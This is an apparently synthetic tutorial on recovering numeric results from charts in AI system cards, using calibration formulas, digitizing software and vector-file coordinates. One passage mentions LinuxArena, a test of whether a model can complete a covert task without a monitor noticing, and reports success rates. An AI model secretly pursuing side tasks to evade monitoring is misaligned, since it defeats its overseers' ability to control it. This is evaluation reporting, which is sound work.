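# Extracting numeric evaluation results from charts in AI system cards

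## What a system card's charts show and leave out

An AI developer publishes a system card with a new model to report the model's results in capability and safety evaluations. Many of these results appear as bar charts, scatter plots or curves with no table of values beside them. To recover the numbers, a reader has to measure the position of each mark, such as the end of a bar or a point in a scatter plot, and convert it into a score. This process is called digitization.

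Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a system card as a document released alongside each model that discusses the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. Some readers call this a "model card". The company's Risk Reports cover all its models together and follow a separate schedule. Anthropic's cards are long, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs past 300 pages. OpenAI writes less, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found that company's card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

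### Who needs the numbers

Some outside readers use system cards to compare models. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in the safety reporting. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reviewed the model's system card to compare it with the more expensive Fable 5.

Some professional evaluators get the numbers directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to METR's statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, along with other material. METR also said it suspected that the staff estimate in an earlier card, that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, was too high. METR could question that estimate because Anthropic had published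 it. The general public does not have the 212 scores and must rely on the charts.

A reader can rank the models in a chart by looking at it, but needs the numbers to measure the gap between two models or compare bars from different cards. Recomputing a trend takes even more data. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' capability scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the first line ended and the second began. To try another breakpoint or drop a model from the fit, an outsider needs the date and score of every point.

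Numeric results are also needed to test a card's claims. In the same card, Anthropic reports with some surprise that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at attacking the Firefox browser after the testers removed the two most useful bugs. The text has no figure for the size of the improvement, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether it needs an explanation.

### What each kind of chart encodes

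In a bar chart, a bar's length is proportional to its value if the axis starts at zero. A grouped bar chart puts several bars side by side in each category and uses colour to tell them apart. For ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic gives each model one bar for a 2-hour limit and another for a 6-hour limit. Readers need to match each bar to the legend before measuring it, to avoid recording its value under the wrong label.

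In a stacked bar, a segment's value is its top edge minus its bottom edge. In the Firefox test in the Opus 5 card, for example, a model tries to build working exploits from known crashes. Opus 5 produced full exploits in 131 of 250 trials (52.4%) and made at least partial progress in 218 (87.2%). A stacked bar of these results would have a lower segment ending at 52.4% and an upper one ending at 87.2%. The upper segment's value would be the difference, 34.8%, which is the 87 trials with only partial progress.

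Each point in a scatter plot encodes two values, often a release date and a score. Error bars add two more, and both ends have to be read because the bars can be asymmetric. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a capability index score of 161.98 with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00, which extends 3.78 points below the score and 7.02 above it. Error bars also mean different things in different charts. On the capability index, they show a 95% interval, which Anthropic calculates by refitting the index 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. In a chart of RNA design scores in the Opus 5 card, similar-looking lines run from a model's worst attempt to its best.

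The RNA chart shows results from eight attempts per model, but in some panels Anthropic leaves out the points for attempts that scored below the median human, as it explains in the caption. A reader who averaged the visible points would overstate the mean of any model with a missing attempt. Counting the points first is a quick check, though overlapping points can also make the count fall below eight.

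A scaling curve plots performance against a resource that the developer can increase, such as training compute, tokens or working time. The horizontal axis is often logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. Only the marked points are test results. Values read from the line between them are estimates, whether the line is a fitted formula or just connects the points.

How to measure a chart depends on whether it is stored as a raster image or a vector graphic. A raster image is a grid of pixels, such as a PNG, a JPEG or a screenshot. A vector graphic is a set of drawing instructions with coordinates, as in SVG files and many PDFs. A vector file contains the position of the top of a bar as a number, but in a raster image the top is only a change of colour between two rows of pixels. A PDF can hold either kind, or both on one page. Zooming in usually shows which kind a chart is,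 because raster edges break up into blocks while vector edges stay sharp.

### Three levels of disclosure

The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 is a good specimen because the amount of help for the reader changes so much within it.

CyberGym results are easy to extract because the system card states the scores in text below the chart. In this benchmark, an agent gets a rough description of a known weakness in open-source software and has to reproduce the weakness. Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks once and reported scores of 0.83 for Mythos Preview, 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Readers need to measure the chart only if two decimals are too coarse for their purpose (0.01 is about 15 tasks).

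Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Anthropic used 35 of them. Its chart covers four models, but only Mythos Preview's score is also in the text. Mythos Preview solved every challenge, with ten attempts at each. The other three models had thirty attempts at each challenge, and their scores appear only in the chart. Scores from older cards are not safe substitutes, because Anthropic warns in the caption that the numbers may differ from those it reported before. It had found grading errors that marked successful submissions as failures. If nothing else changed, the corrected scores must be at least as high as the old ones, but readers need the chart to find the size of any increase.

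At the third level, the text gives no individual scores. One example is the April card's section on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic plots the models as points and quotes only the slope ratios. The two Firefox charts in that card are at the same level. Anthropic describes the set-up in detail, including the five trials for each of 50 crash categories and the three grades a trial could earn. It then states that Mythos Preview "dramatically outperforms" the two older models, but gives no score for any of the three.

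Later cards sometimes give more of the numbers in the text. In July Anthropic quoted Firefox results for all three models it discussed, and results for four models on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyber operations: 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 3.3% for Sonnet 5. It also began to quote AECI scores with intervals, for two models in July and three in September, but showed the older models only as points on the plot. In each row below, the section on the evaluation still gives the main result only in a chart.

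| Evaluation | Card | What the text gives | What only the chart gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitGym | Opus 5, July 2026 | 869 targets, two time limits | Successful exploits per model |
| Blocking of vulnerability searches | Opus 5, July 2026 | How the sample was drawn and graded | Block rates per model |
| Coverage of harmful cyber requests | Opus 5, July 2026 | "Nearly the same" as Fable 5 | Share of harmful examples flagged |
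| Automated attacks on the safeguards | Opus 5, July 2026 | A limit of 400 calls, a "very low" success rate | The success rate |
| CoBench | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Rank order, a bar of 85% | All the scores |

Four of these five bear on safeguards or attack capability, where readers have the most reason to want the figure. The fifth, CoBench, tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved, given the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at the time. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model cannot do so. A score of 80% would be much weaker evidence than 40%, and readers cannot tell from the text which is closer to the actual score.

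### Where to look before measuring

A published number, even a rounded one, is usually better than a value measured from the chart, so it makes sense to look for one first. The search should start at the chart and work outwards, because numbers further away are more likely to come from a different run of the test.

Bar labels, the digits printed on or beside the bars, are the first thing to check. In a vector chart, they are often stored as text that a reader can select and copy.

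A chart's caption may state a value outright. In the AECI captions of July and September, Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 3.5 anchors the scale at 130, so readers know the value of that point without measuring it. More often, the caption gives the test conditions, such as the number of trials, the meaning of the error bars or the model's settings.

The next place to look is the running text of the entire card, not just the paragraph under the figure. The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a covert task without a monitor noticing. Some ninety pages earlier, in the discussion of alignment risk, Anthropic gives two of the model's success rates: 22% with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Searching the document for the benchmark's name finds such numbers in seconds.

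Tables and appendices are the fourth place to look. The appendix of the Mythos Preview card, for instance, gives welfare interview results question by question. Captions don't reliably identify tables. In the Opus 5 card, the "figure" for ExploitBench is a table with three measures for four models, and the "table" that Anthropic announces in the ExploitGym section is a bar chart.

Revised system cards list corrections in a changelog near the front. Some corrections are tiny. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowers a score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Others change what a chart's values refer to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 replaced a figure because the first version showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, instead of the semi-private set. A careful digitization of the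 old figure would have given accurate values for the wrong test set. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, so values read correctly from the earlier figures could have been assigned to the wrong model. A correction can also change only the test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".

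If the developer or a benchmark's maintainer also has an interactive version of the chart on the web, the browser's developer tools list the files that the page loads. A JSON or CSV file among them may hold the plotted values at full precision. However, an online chart that looks like the same one may show different data. Anthropic's later cards link to Epoch AI's interactive graph of the public capabilities index, but Anthropic warns in its captions that its own scores are not directly comparable to that index. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic revised the naming in it to distinguish the two indices.

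At least three editions of the Opus 4.6 card are online at separate addresses: Anthropic's first edition, which has no changelog, one with corrections up to 10 February 2026, and one whose changelog has an entry for 17 February. Two people citing "the Opus 4.6 card" can therefore report different MMMU-Pro scores, so a score read from the card should be reported with the edition's date.

Cards for later models often repeat results for earlier ones, and the repeated results need the most care. Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1 on the AECI in July, then at 160.73 in September after refitting the whole index with new data. Anthropic correctly describes such shifts as well within its error bars. But the 1.37-point shift is larger than the 1.27-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the September figures, so a score from one edition cannot be used for a point on the other edition's chart.

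## Turning positions on an image into values

If the reader can't find a printed number in the card, they have to measure the chart. This is simplest on a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal differences in value. The reader first needs two calibration points, which are positions on the axis with known values, usually labeled gridlines or tick marks.

Suppose the first calibration point lies at position y0 and has the value v0, and the second lies at y1 and has the value v1. If a mark at position y lies a quarter of the way from y0 to y1, its value lies a quarter of the way from v0 to v1. The same holds for any other fraction:

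(value − v0)/(v1 − v0) = (y − y0)/(y1 − y0)

Solving for the value gives the conversion:

value = v0 + (y − y0)(v1 − v0)/(y1 − y0)

In a hypothetical bar chart of success rates, the 20% gridline is at pixel row 680 and the 100% gridline is at row 120, so 560 rows cover 80 percentage points, or 7 rows per point. A bar whose top is at row 400 has the value 20 + (400 − 680)(100 − 20)/(120 − 680) = 60%.

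The higher value has the lower row number because pixel rows usually count downwards. In Pillow, a Python image library, (0, 0) is the upper left corner of the image. The formula handles this reversal without an extra step, as long as both row subtractions run in the same order. Writing y0 − y in the first bracket but leaving y1 − y0 unchanged would give −20% for the mark at row 400.

Programs also differ by half a pixel in how they give positions. Pillow's coordinates refer to the corners of pixels, so the centre of the first pixel is at (0.5, 0.5), while some image editors number that pixel's row 0. The difference cancels out of the formula if the reader uses the same convention for the calibration points and the marks. All rows given here for the invented chart follow Pillow's convention, so a gridline that fills pixel rows 679 and 680 has its middle at 680.

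### Choosing and checking the calibration points

Automeris' *Digitize Charts*, the manual for the program WebPlotDigitizer, recommends placing calibration points as far apart as possible. In the invented chart, if the reader clicks the 100% gridline one row off, the value for a bar at 95% is wrong by about 0.13 points. If the reader instead calibrates on the 40% and 60% gridlines, which are only 140 rows apart, and misplaces the upper one by a row, the error at 95% is about 0.39 points. The error is larger because it keeps growing with distance beyond the calibrated range, and the bar lies well outside that range.

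Compilers of EXFOR, a database of nuclear reaction measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps maintain, take some of their data from published figures. The IAEA's *Digitization Procedure* tells them to mark the ends of each scale with special care and to recheck the values there afterwards. *Comparison of two different data digitization presented in E2254 and F0164* (Dunaeva, 2024) examines two teams' readings of the same figures and concludes that accuracy depends on which scale marks the compiler picks and how carefully they are entered. It recommends choosing marks that enclose all the data.

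Two points always define a line, so the formula returns plausible numbers even when one of the points is wrong. Checking a third tick exposes the mistake. On the invented chart, the formula should return 40% for the gridline at row 540. If the reader assumed that the bottom of the axis was 0% when it was 20%, the formula would return 25% instead. The check also catches a mistyped label, a click on the wrong gridline and a logarithmic axis treated as linear.

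The third tick should not be halfway between the other two, because a halfway tick gets the correct value even if the reader swaps their labels. If the reader enters 100 for the bottom gridline (20%) and 20 for the top one (100%), the 60% gridline still reads 60%, but the 40% gridline reads 80%.

Small irregularities are normal in old scanned figures. In an example from Dunaeva, gaps between scale marks that should have been equal measured 130, 128 and 130 units. Plotting software places marks accurately, so a mismatch of more than a pixel or so in a recent software-drawn chart is worth checking.

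### Correcting a tilted or skewed image

A screenshot of a PDF is normally level, but a scan of a printed page or a photograph of a screen may be tilted. Even a small tilt matters in a wide chart. Suppose someone has scanned the invented chart slightly crooked, and the 20% gridline drops from row 680 at the axis (column 100) to row 687 at column 900. The slope is 7/800, or about half a degree. A bar at column 740 then appears 5.6 rows too low, which lowers the score read from it by 0.8 points.

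The correction needs one extra measurement. The reader marks two distant points on the same gridline and divides the difference in rows by the difference in columns to get the slope m. Every row y, including those of the calibration points, then becomes

y − m(x − xa)

where x is the column of the mark and xa is the column of the axis. This levels the gridlines, and the ordinary conversion works again. It also works for a skewed image, in which the two axes no longer meet at a right angle, because the gridlines are still parallel and a mark's value depends only on its position relative to them.

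Gridlines converge in a photograph taken at an angle, so no single slope fits all of them. Version 4.8 of Ankit Rohatgi's WebPlotDigitizer can correct this. The reader clicks the four corners of a region, and the program straightens it. *Transformations of plots produced by Web-ZVView using 2D-calibration* (Zerkin, 2017) describes an IAEA tool for worse cases. It takes a list of scale marks, each with two pixel positions, so the correction can vary across the figure.

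WebPlotDigitizer corrects the rotation of scatter plots automatically and can optionally do the same for bar charts. It calculates the tilt only from the calibration points, so if the reader clicks one point on the vertical axis and another far to the right of it, the program may correct a tilt that isn't there. According to the release notes, version 4.4 added a switch to turn the correction off.

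### WebPlotDigitizer, step by step

WebPlotDigitizer runs in a web browser, and users sign up on the Automeris website. The version to cite is 5.2 (Rohatgi, *WebPlotDigitizer*). Reading values from a chart with it takes six steps.

1. Load the image. The program accepts a dragged file, a pasted screenshot or a whole PDF. Most browsers can handle JPEG, PNG, BMP and GIF, but a TIFF file needs converting first.
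2. Choose the chart type. "Bar Chart" is for charts with categories on one axis, and "2D (X-Y) Plot" is for scatter plots and curves. Histograms also need the X-Y type, because both of their axes are continuous.
3. Click the calibration points and type in their values. A bar chart needs two points on the value axis, and an X-Y plot needs two on each axis. The arrow keys nudge a selected point into place. The program does not understand 1/2 or 10^-3, so these have to be 0.5 and 1e-3, and a release date has to look like 2026/07/24.
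4. Mark the data. Pressing A and clicking adds a point, S adjusts one and D deletes one. In a bar chart, each point can carry the name of its bar.
5. Open "View Data", set the number of decimals, and export the values as a CSV file or copy them into a spreadsheet.
6. Save the project. As Automeris' *Handling Digitized Data* explains, a .tar file holds the points, the calibration and the original image, while a .json file leaves out the image.

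Marking by hand is quick enough for a chart with a dozen bars, but automatic extraction is worthwhile for a curve or a crowded scatter plot. The reader paints a mask over the data, picks the colour of one model's marks and sets a colour distance, which is how far a pixel may differ from that colour and still count. A filter button shows which pixels qualify. The reader then chooses an algorithm. "Averaging Window" suits continuous curves and well-spaced points, "X Step" samples a curve at regular intervals, and "Template Matching" searches for copies of a sample marker, which helps when two models share a colour but have different marker shapes.

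In a grouped bar chart, the reader repeats this once per colour. The legend has to stay outside the mask, because its swatches match the bars and the program would count them as data. Gridlines in a similar colour can also produce false points. The program can remove gridlines, but its default settings are meant for solid black lines, and the ones in system cards are often pale grey.

### PlotDigitizer and measuring by hand

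PlotDigitizer is a separate program that works similarly, and the two differ mainly in convenience and in what they save. According to PlotDigitizer's *Documentation*, which covers the paid Pro version, the calibration fields accept expressions such as 7/2 or 6*10^-4. Pro can also rotate a crooked image. Changing the calibration updates every extracted value, so a reader who finds a mistake in the axis calibration does not have to click the marks again.

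PlotDigitizer's greyscale filter turns bars of different colours into a single colour, so the program can trace them all at once. This is useful for a plain bar chart but a bad idea for a grouped one, where only colour distinguishes the models. PlotDigitizer has no autosave. Its manual describes saved datasets and many export formats, but no project file that keeps the image with the calibration, so the reader has to keep those separately. WebPlotDigitizer's .tar file is the better format for a reading that other people may want to check.

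PlotDigitizer (2025) also has a free online version that follows the same basic steps. An older Java program has almost the same name, Plot Digitizer, so "read with PlotDigitizer" is ambiguous without a version number or web address.

A reader can also extract the values without either program. *Pulling values from a graph without an LLM* (Dr. Drang, 2026) uses the drawing program OmniGraffle and a short script to measure the 29 points on a chart of how hawkish a commentator's remarks on monetary policy had been over the years. Dr. Drang did this after the language models Claude and ChatGPT made mistakes reading the same chart.

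He took the dates from the axis labels with text recognition, which left only the heights to measure. To locate the zero line, he drew a rectangle with its top edge along the horizontal axis. That edge was 581 points (OmniGraffle's unit of length) below the top of the page. He then stretched a second rectangle from the "-4" label to the "4" label. It was 512.6 points high, and dividing by the 8 units between those labels gave 64.075 points per unit.

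Next he laid a diamond of the same size as the chart's markers over each of the 29 points. OmniGraffle gives the position of a shape's top edge, and the diamonds were 26.4 points tall, so the script had to add 13.2 to reach the centre:

value = (581 − top edge − 13.2)/64.075

This is the linear conversion with v0 = 0. The first diamond's centre was about 113.9 points above the zero line, which gives 1.78. The script printed 1.777610453442, which Dr. Drang said was far more digits than the method justified.

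The job took a little over half an hour. The first draft of the script multiplied by the scale instead of dividing by it, and he noticed because the results were so far off, but smaller mistakes are harder to spot. A third tick would have been an easy check to add here, since the zero line should lie halfway between the "-4" and "4" labels.

Measuring by hand makes every step visible. Laying a copy of the marker over the original also locates its centre more reliably than clicking where the centre seems to be. But the reader has to write the conversion and keep track of the order of the marks. OmniGraffle listed the newest shape first, so Dr. Drang drew the diamonds from right to left to get the values in date order. For most charts a digitizing program is faster, and Rohatgi's can display its conversion equations so anyone can check them.

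### Where exactly to measure

The formula converts whatever position the reader gives it, so the reader has to decide which part of a mark stands for the value.

In an SVG graphic, a bar's outline is drawn half inside and half outside the edge of the bar, as O'Reilly's *Elegant outlines with SVG paint-order* explains, so the value is at the middle of the outline. With a 4-pixel outline, the visible top of the bar is 2 pixels too high. Other drawing software may put the whole outline inside the bar. If the developer has printed a value on any bar in the chart, measuring that bar shows where the outline was drawn.

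If a bar has rounded corners, the reader should measure at the middle of its end, since the corners fall short of the full height.

To find the value of a stacked segment, the reader subtracts the value at its lower edge from the value at its upper edge. The starting value v0 cancels, so only the scale matters. At 7 rows per point, a segment from row 540 up to row 435 represents 105/7 = 15 points. Designers often separate segments with a thin white line, in which case the boundary is the middle of that line.

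The conversion still works on a truncated axis, which starts above zero, because it uses the printed labels and not the foot of the bar. Dividing the bar's length by the height of the chart gives the wrong value. In a stacked chart with a truncated axis, the lowest segment begins at zero, below the visible chart, so its value is the full reading at its upper edge. If the axis has a break, usually drawn as a zigzag, both calibration points have to be on the same side of the break as the mark.

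The cap of an error bar has some thickness, and the value is at the middle of it. If there is no cap, the reader measures the end of the line itself. The lower half of an error bar often runs through a dark bar of nearly the same colour, which makes its end hard to see. The reader shouldn't calculate that end from the length of the upper half, because the two halves can differ, as they do in Anthropic's asymmetric intervals. Zooming in or raising the contrast usually reveals the hidden end, and if it doesn't, the reader should record it as missing. Version 4.8 of WebPlotDigitizer has "point groups" that keep a central value together with both ends of its error bar.

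Overlapping points are the hardest to measure. If part of a round marker is visible, the reader can lay a circle of the same size over the visible edge and use the circle's centre as the point's position. If one marker completely hides another, the hidden point can't be measured, and the reader can tell that it is missing only by comparing the number of visible points with the number expected.

### A worked example

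The invented chart has three bars, for Models A, B and C, each with a 4-pixel outline that straddles the bar's edge. Model C also has an error bar with 2-pixel caps. The 20% gridline is at row 680 and the 100% gridline is at row 120. The 40% gridline is at row 540, which is consistent with a linear scale.

The reader measures the outer edge of each outline and adds 2 rows to reach the middle. For Model A this gives 411 + 2 = 413, and the conversion is

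20 + (413 − 680)(80)/(−560) = 20 + 38.14 = 58.14%

The other marks work the same way, except that the caps need no correction because the reader measured their middles directly.

| Mark | Measured row | Row after correction | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, top of bar | 411 | 413 | 58.14% |
| Model B, top of bar | 270 | 272 | 78.29% |
| Model C, top of bar | 515 | 517 | 43.29% |
| Model C, upper cap | 479 | 479 | 48.71% |
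| Model C, lower cap | 566 | 566 | 36.29% |

One pixel row equals 0.14 percentage points, so the second decimal is not meaningful and the reader should report 58.1%, 78.3% and 43.3%. Ignoring the outline would have raised each bar's value by 0.29 points, enough to change the first decimal.

Model C's error bar reaches 5.4 points above its score and 7.0 below. A reader who measured only the upper half and mirrored it would put the lower end at 37.9% instead of 36.3%.

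Misreading the truncated axis could have caused a much larger error. If the reader had taken the bottom of the bars as 0%, Model A's score would have come out at 47.7%, more than ten points too low. The truncation also makes the gap between the models look larger than it is. Model B's bar is 53% taller than Model A's, but its score is only 35% higher.

### Recording the measurement

To check values read from a chart, someone else needs the figure and the calibration data as well as the table of values. In *Advice for improving the reproducibility of data extraction in meta-analysis*, Ivimey-Cook, Noble and colleagues looked at 55 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. All 55 cited metaDigitise, a program that stores the figures and calibration so that others can check the reading, but only four supplied the figures they had measured and only two supplied the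 calibration data.

Nilsonne and Ahnström (2023) describe a routine in *Digitization of data from published plots v1.0* that fits a system card with few changes. For each figure, they make a dated folder with a short text file listing the source, the name of the person who took the reading and the software version. They save the image at the highest resolution available. If the figure exists only in a PDF, they zoom in as far as the screen allows and take a screenshot. Zooming adds detail only if the chart is a vector graphic.

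If the image is resized after it is measured, the recorded pixel rows will no longer match it. PNG is safer than JPEG because JPEG compression blurs the edges of bars.

For the invented chart, a full record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Document | Card title, edition of 3 March 2026, checksum of the PDF |
| Location | Page 41, second chart |
| Image | PNG, 1,200 × 800 pixels, screenshot at 300% zoom, not resized |
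| Software | WebPlotDigitizer 5.2, bar chart axes, points marked by hand |
| Calibration points | 20% at row 680, 100% at row 120 |
| Third tick | 40% expected at row 540, found at row 540 |
| Raw positions | A 411, B 270, C 515; caps of C at 479 and 566 |
| Corrections | 2 rows added to bar tops for the outline; no tilt |
| Count | 3 bars expected, 3 found |

The checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, matters because a developer can replace a PDF without changing its address. If two people's checksums differ, they have different files, even if the covers show the same date.

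The raw pixel positions are the most valuable entry. If someone later finds that the outline lay entirely inside the bars, they can remove the 2 rows and recompute every score without opening the image. With only the final percentages, they would have to start over. WebPlotDigitizer's project files store the pixel positions with the values, so the reader only has to save and share those files.

Nilsonne and Ahnström also save a copy of the figure with the calibration points and the marked data drawn over it. A skipped bar or a point assigned to the wrong model is much easier to spot in this picture than in a column of numbers. The IAEA has a similar check for EXFOR, in which the compiler replots the extracted data and lays the new plot over the original. In one of the IAEA's examples, the overlay showed that the upper error bars on several points were too short.

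## Reading exact coordinates from PDF and SVG charts

With a vector graphic, the reader can take the coordinates from the file instead of clicking on an image. The reader then uses the calibration points and the conversion formula as before.

Many published charts are vector graphics. *ChartDetective*, by Masson, Malacria and colleagues, classified 5,855 charts from papers at a human-computer interaction conference and found that 38% were. It also cites an earlier count of up to 70% across fifty leading computer science conferences.

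### Finding out what the PDF contains

Zooming in doesn't always show whether a chart is a vector graphic, because a very high-resolution screenshot can stay sharp even when greatly enlarged. A better test is to open the page in a drawing program such as Inkscape and click on a bar. If the click selects only that bar (after ungrouping, if necessary), the chart is a vector graphic. If it selects the whole chart as one rectangle that the program can't ungroup, the chart is a raster image. Selectable axis labels are weaker evidence, since the developer may have placed text over a raster image.

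The command-line program pdfimages, part of the free Poppler tools, lists every raster image in a PDF with its page and size in pixels. If the chart is listed, pdfimages can save it at its original resolution, which is better than a screenshot.

### How a PDF stores a chart

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands, each written after the numbers it uses. PDF software usually compresses the list, so it has to be decompressed with a program such as qpdf before it can be read in a text editor. Most charts use only a few kinds of command.

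| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `x y w h re` | Adds a rectangle with its lower left corner at (x, y), width w and height h |
| `x y m`, `x y l` | Starts a path at a point; extends it with a straight line to another point |
| `r g b rg` | Sets the fill colour, with red, green and blue from 0 to 1 |
| `a b c d e f cm` | Changes the coordinate system for the commands that follow |
| `/P0 Do` | Draws a stored object, such as a marker |
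| `q`, `Q` | Saves and restores the coordinate system and colours |

The `cm` command causes the most trouble. Its six numbers form a transformation matrix, which turns a position (x, y) into

x′ = ax + cy + e

y′ = bx + dy + f

If a and d are 1 and b and c are 0, the matrix shifts everything by e and f. Several matrices in a row combine, so each shift starts from where the last one ended.

A post on a software engineering blog, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling*, prints some commands from a scatter plot in a 2022 paper by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Without their colours, the first two circles are:

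```
1 0 0 1 154.0359138125 299.7658568695 cm /P0 Do
1 0 0 1 -2.4321790463 -34.8834544196 cm /P0 Do
```

The first circle is at (154.04, 299.77). The second is at (151.60, 264.88), because its shift starts from the first circle.

The last two numbers in the `re` command for the rectangle that frames this plot, 421.19 and 340.96, are its width and height. The blog post mistakenly describes them as the coordinates of the top right corner, which is at (505.05, 413.53).

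### From an SVG file to scores

Few readers will want to work through PDF commands by hand. Converting the page to SVG gives a text file with named shapes, which any browser can display. For page 41 of a system card, the command with Poppler's converter is:

```
pdftocairo -svg -f 41 -l 41 card.pdf page41.svg
```

In an SVG file, `rect` is a rectangle, `path` is a line or an outline, and `g` is a group of shapes. A `transform` attribute can hold a six-number matrix like those used in PDFs. Vertical coordinates increase downwards unless a matrix flips them.

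Suppose a developer's PDF contains the invented chart of Models A, B and C as a vector graphic, and the converted file includes these lines:

```
<path d="M 60 340 H 460"/>
<path d="M 60 60 H 460"/>
<g transform="matrix(0.5 0 0 -0.5 60 340)">
  <rect x="80" y="0" width="120" height="267.4"/>
  <rect x="320" y="0" width="120" height="408.1"/>
  <rect x="560" y="0" width="120" height="163.1"/>
</g>
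```

The two paths are gridlines at vertical positions 340 and 60, labeled 20% and 100%. The 280 units between them cover 80 percentage points, or 3.5 units per point.

The bars are in a group with its own transformation matrix, which halves every length, flips the vertical direction and puts the origin at the left end of the 20% gridline. Model A's rectangle has a height of 267.4 inside the group, so it is 133.7 units high on the page. The axis starts at 20% and each percentage point takes up 3.5 page units, so the score is 20 + 133.7/3.5 = 58.2%.

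| Model | Height in the file | Height on the page | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 267.4 | 133.7 | 58.2% |
| B | 408.1 | 204.05 | 78.3% |
| C | 163.1 | 81.55 | 43.3% |

A reader who overlooked the matrix would get 96.4% for Model A, which is at least possible, and 136.6% for Model B, which isn't.

The scores agree with the pixel measurements to within 0.1 points. They need no correction for the bars' outlines because a rectangle's coordinates describe its true edge, and the outline's thickness is a separate attribute.

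Real files are rarely this simple. A bar may be a path with four corners, whose height is the difference between two vertical coordinates. Masson and colleagues found charts in which a single path draws all the bars, or even the data and the legend together. In others, a dashed line consists of many short lines, and the plotting library matplotlib tends to split one curve into several connected pieces. The reader has to split or join these shapes until each one matches a mark in the chart.

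### What limits precision without pixels

Rounding is seldom a problem. A PDF can give positions to about five decimal places, according to Masson and colleagues, and the SVG format sets no limit. They calculate that a raster image would need 100 million pixels along an axis from 0 to 1,000 to match five decimal places. Conversion can lose some digits, but even if a converter rounded page positions to one decimal place, the top of a bar in the invented chart would move by at most 0.05 units, or 0.014 percentage points, which is a tenth of what one pixel row represented.

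The program that drew the chart may have placed the marks inaccurately. Masson and colleagues made a bar chart in Microsoft Excel with values of exactly 10 and 20, and found that one bar ended slightly above its gridline and the other slightly below. No extraction method can correct this without the original values.

A vector file can also contain shapes that are invisible on the page. If one marker completely covers another, the hidden point usually still has its own coordinates in the file, so the reader can recover data that a screenshot would miss. Other hidden shapes are not data, such as gridlines that a designer coloured white instead of deleting. A file can also repeat commands. In DeepMind's scatter plot, the plotting software wrote each circle's fill colour twice, so a script that counted colour commands would find twice as many points as there are.

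### ChartDetective

ChartDetective, which Masson and colleagues released in 2023, lets users extract data from a vector chart without reading any code. It runs in a web browser. The user uploads a PDF or SVG file, selects a chart and drags its parts into a table. To calibrate an axis, the user drops at least two tick marks on it. Bars, lines, scatter points and box plots each have their own drop zone. ChartDetective takes values from the top of a vertical bar and the centre of a marker, so the user never has to decide exactly where to click.

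ChartDetective's colour and shape filters can hide everything except, say, the red circles. After extraction, shapes turn translucent and the user can no longer select them, so anything underneath is accessible. The program redraws the chart from the extracted values beside the original, which makes missing points easy to spot, and exports the table as a CSV file. If the PDF stores letters as shapes, the program uses text recognition to read them.

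Masson and colleagues asked 13 people to extract data from 12 published charts. Of the values they extracted, 99% matched those one of the program's developers had obtained with it. Each chart took just over three minutes on average. Some mistakes came from assigning marks wrongly. In one scatter plot, three participants included circles from the legend as data. In another, some participants merged two series that shared a colour but had different symbols.

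In a second test, one of the developers extracted data from 42 charts for which the team had the original values. The average relative error was 0.11% with ChartDetective and 0.50% with WebPlotDigitizer on raster versions of the same charts. ChartDetective recovered the exact values from charts made with matplotlib, ggplot2 and Plotly, but had an average error of 0.24% on the Excel charts. The developer was an experienced user with no time limit, so these error rates are closer to the best achievable than to typical ones.

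The published version has no extractor for stacked bars, which are common in system cards. For those, the reader can use the rectangle heights in the SVG file.

### Epoch AI's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data

The best-documented use of vector extraction in AI concerns the DeepMind paper with the scatter plot, for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. They concluded that both should grow at the same rate. On that basis they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or 20 tokens per parameter.

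They reached this result by three methods. The third fits a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The paper gives the five fitted numbers but shows the individual training runs only in charts.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, needed the data from the runs to repeat the fit. They saved the PDF as SVG and wrote a script that read the position and fill colour of every circle in the scatter plot.

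A circle's horizontal position gave the model's training compute, and its vertical position gave the model's size. (One sentence in Epoch's paper swaps the two axes.) Training compute is approximately 6ND, where N is the model's size and D is the number of training tokens, so D can be calculated from the other two values.

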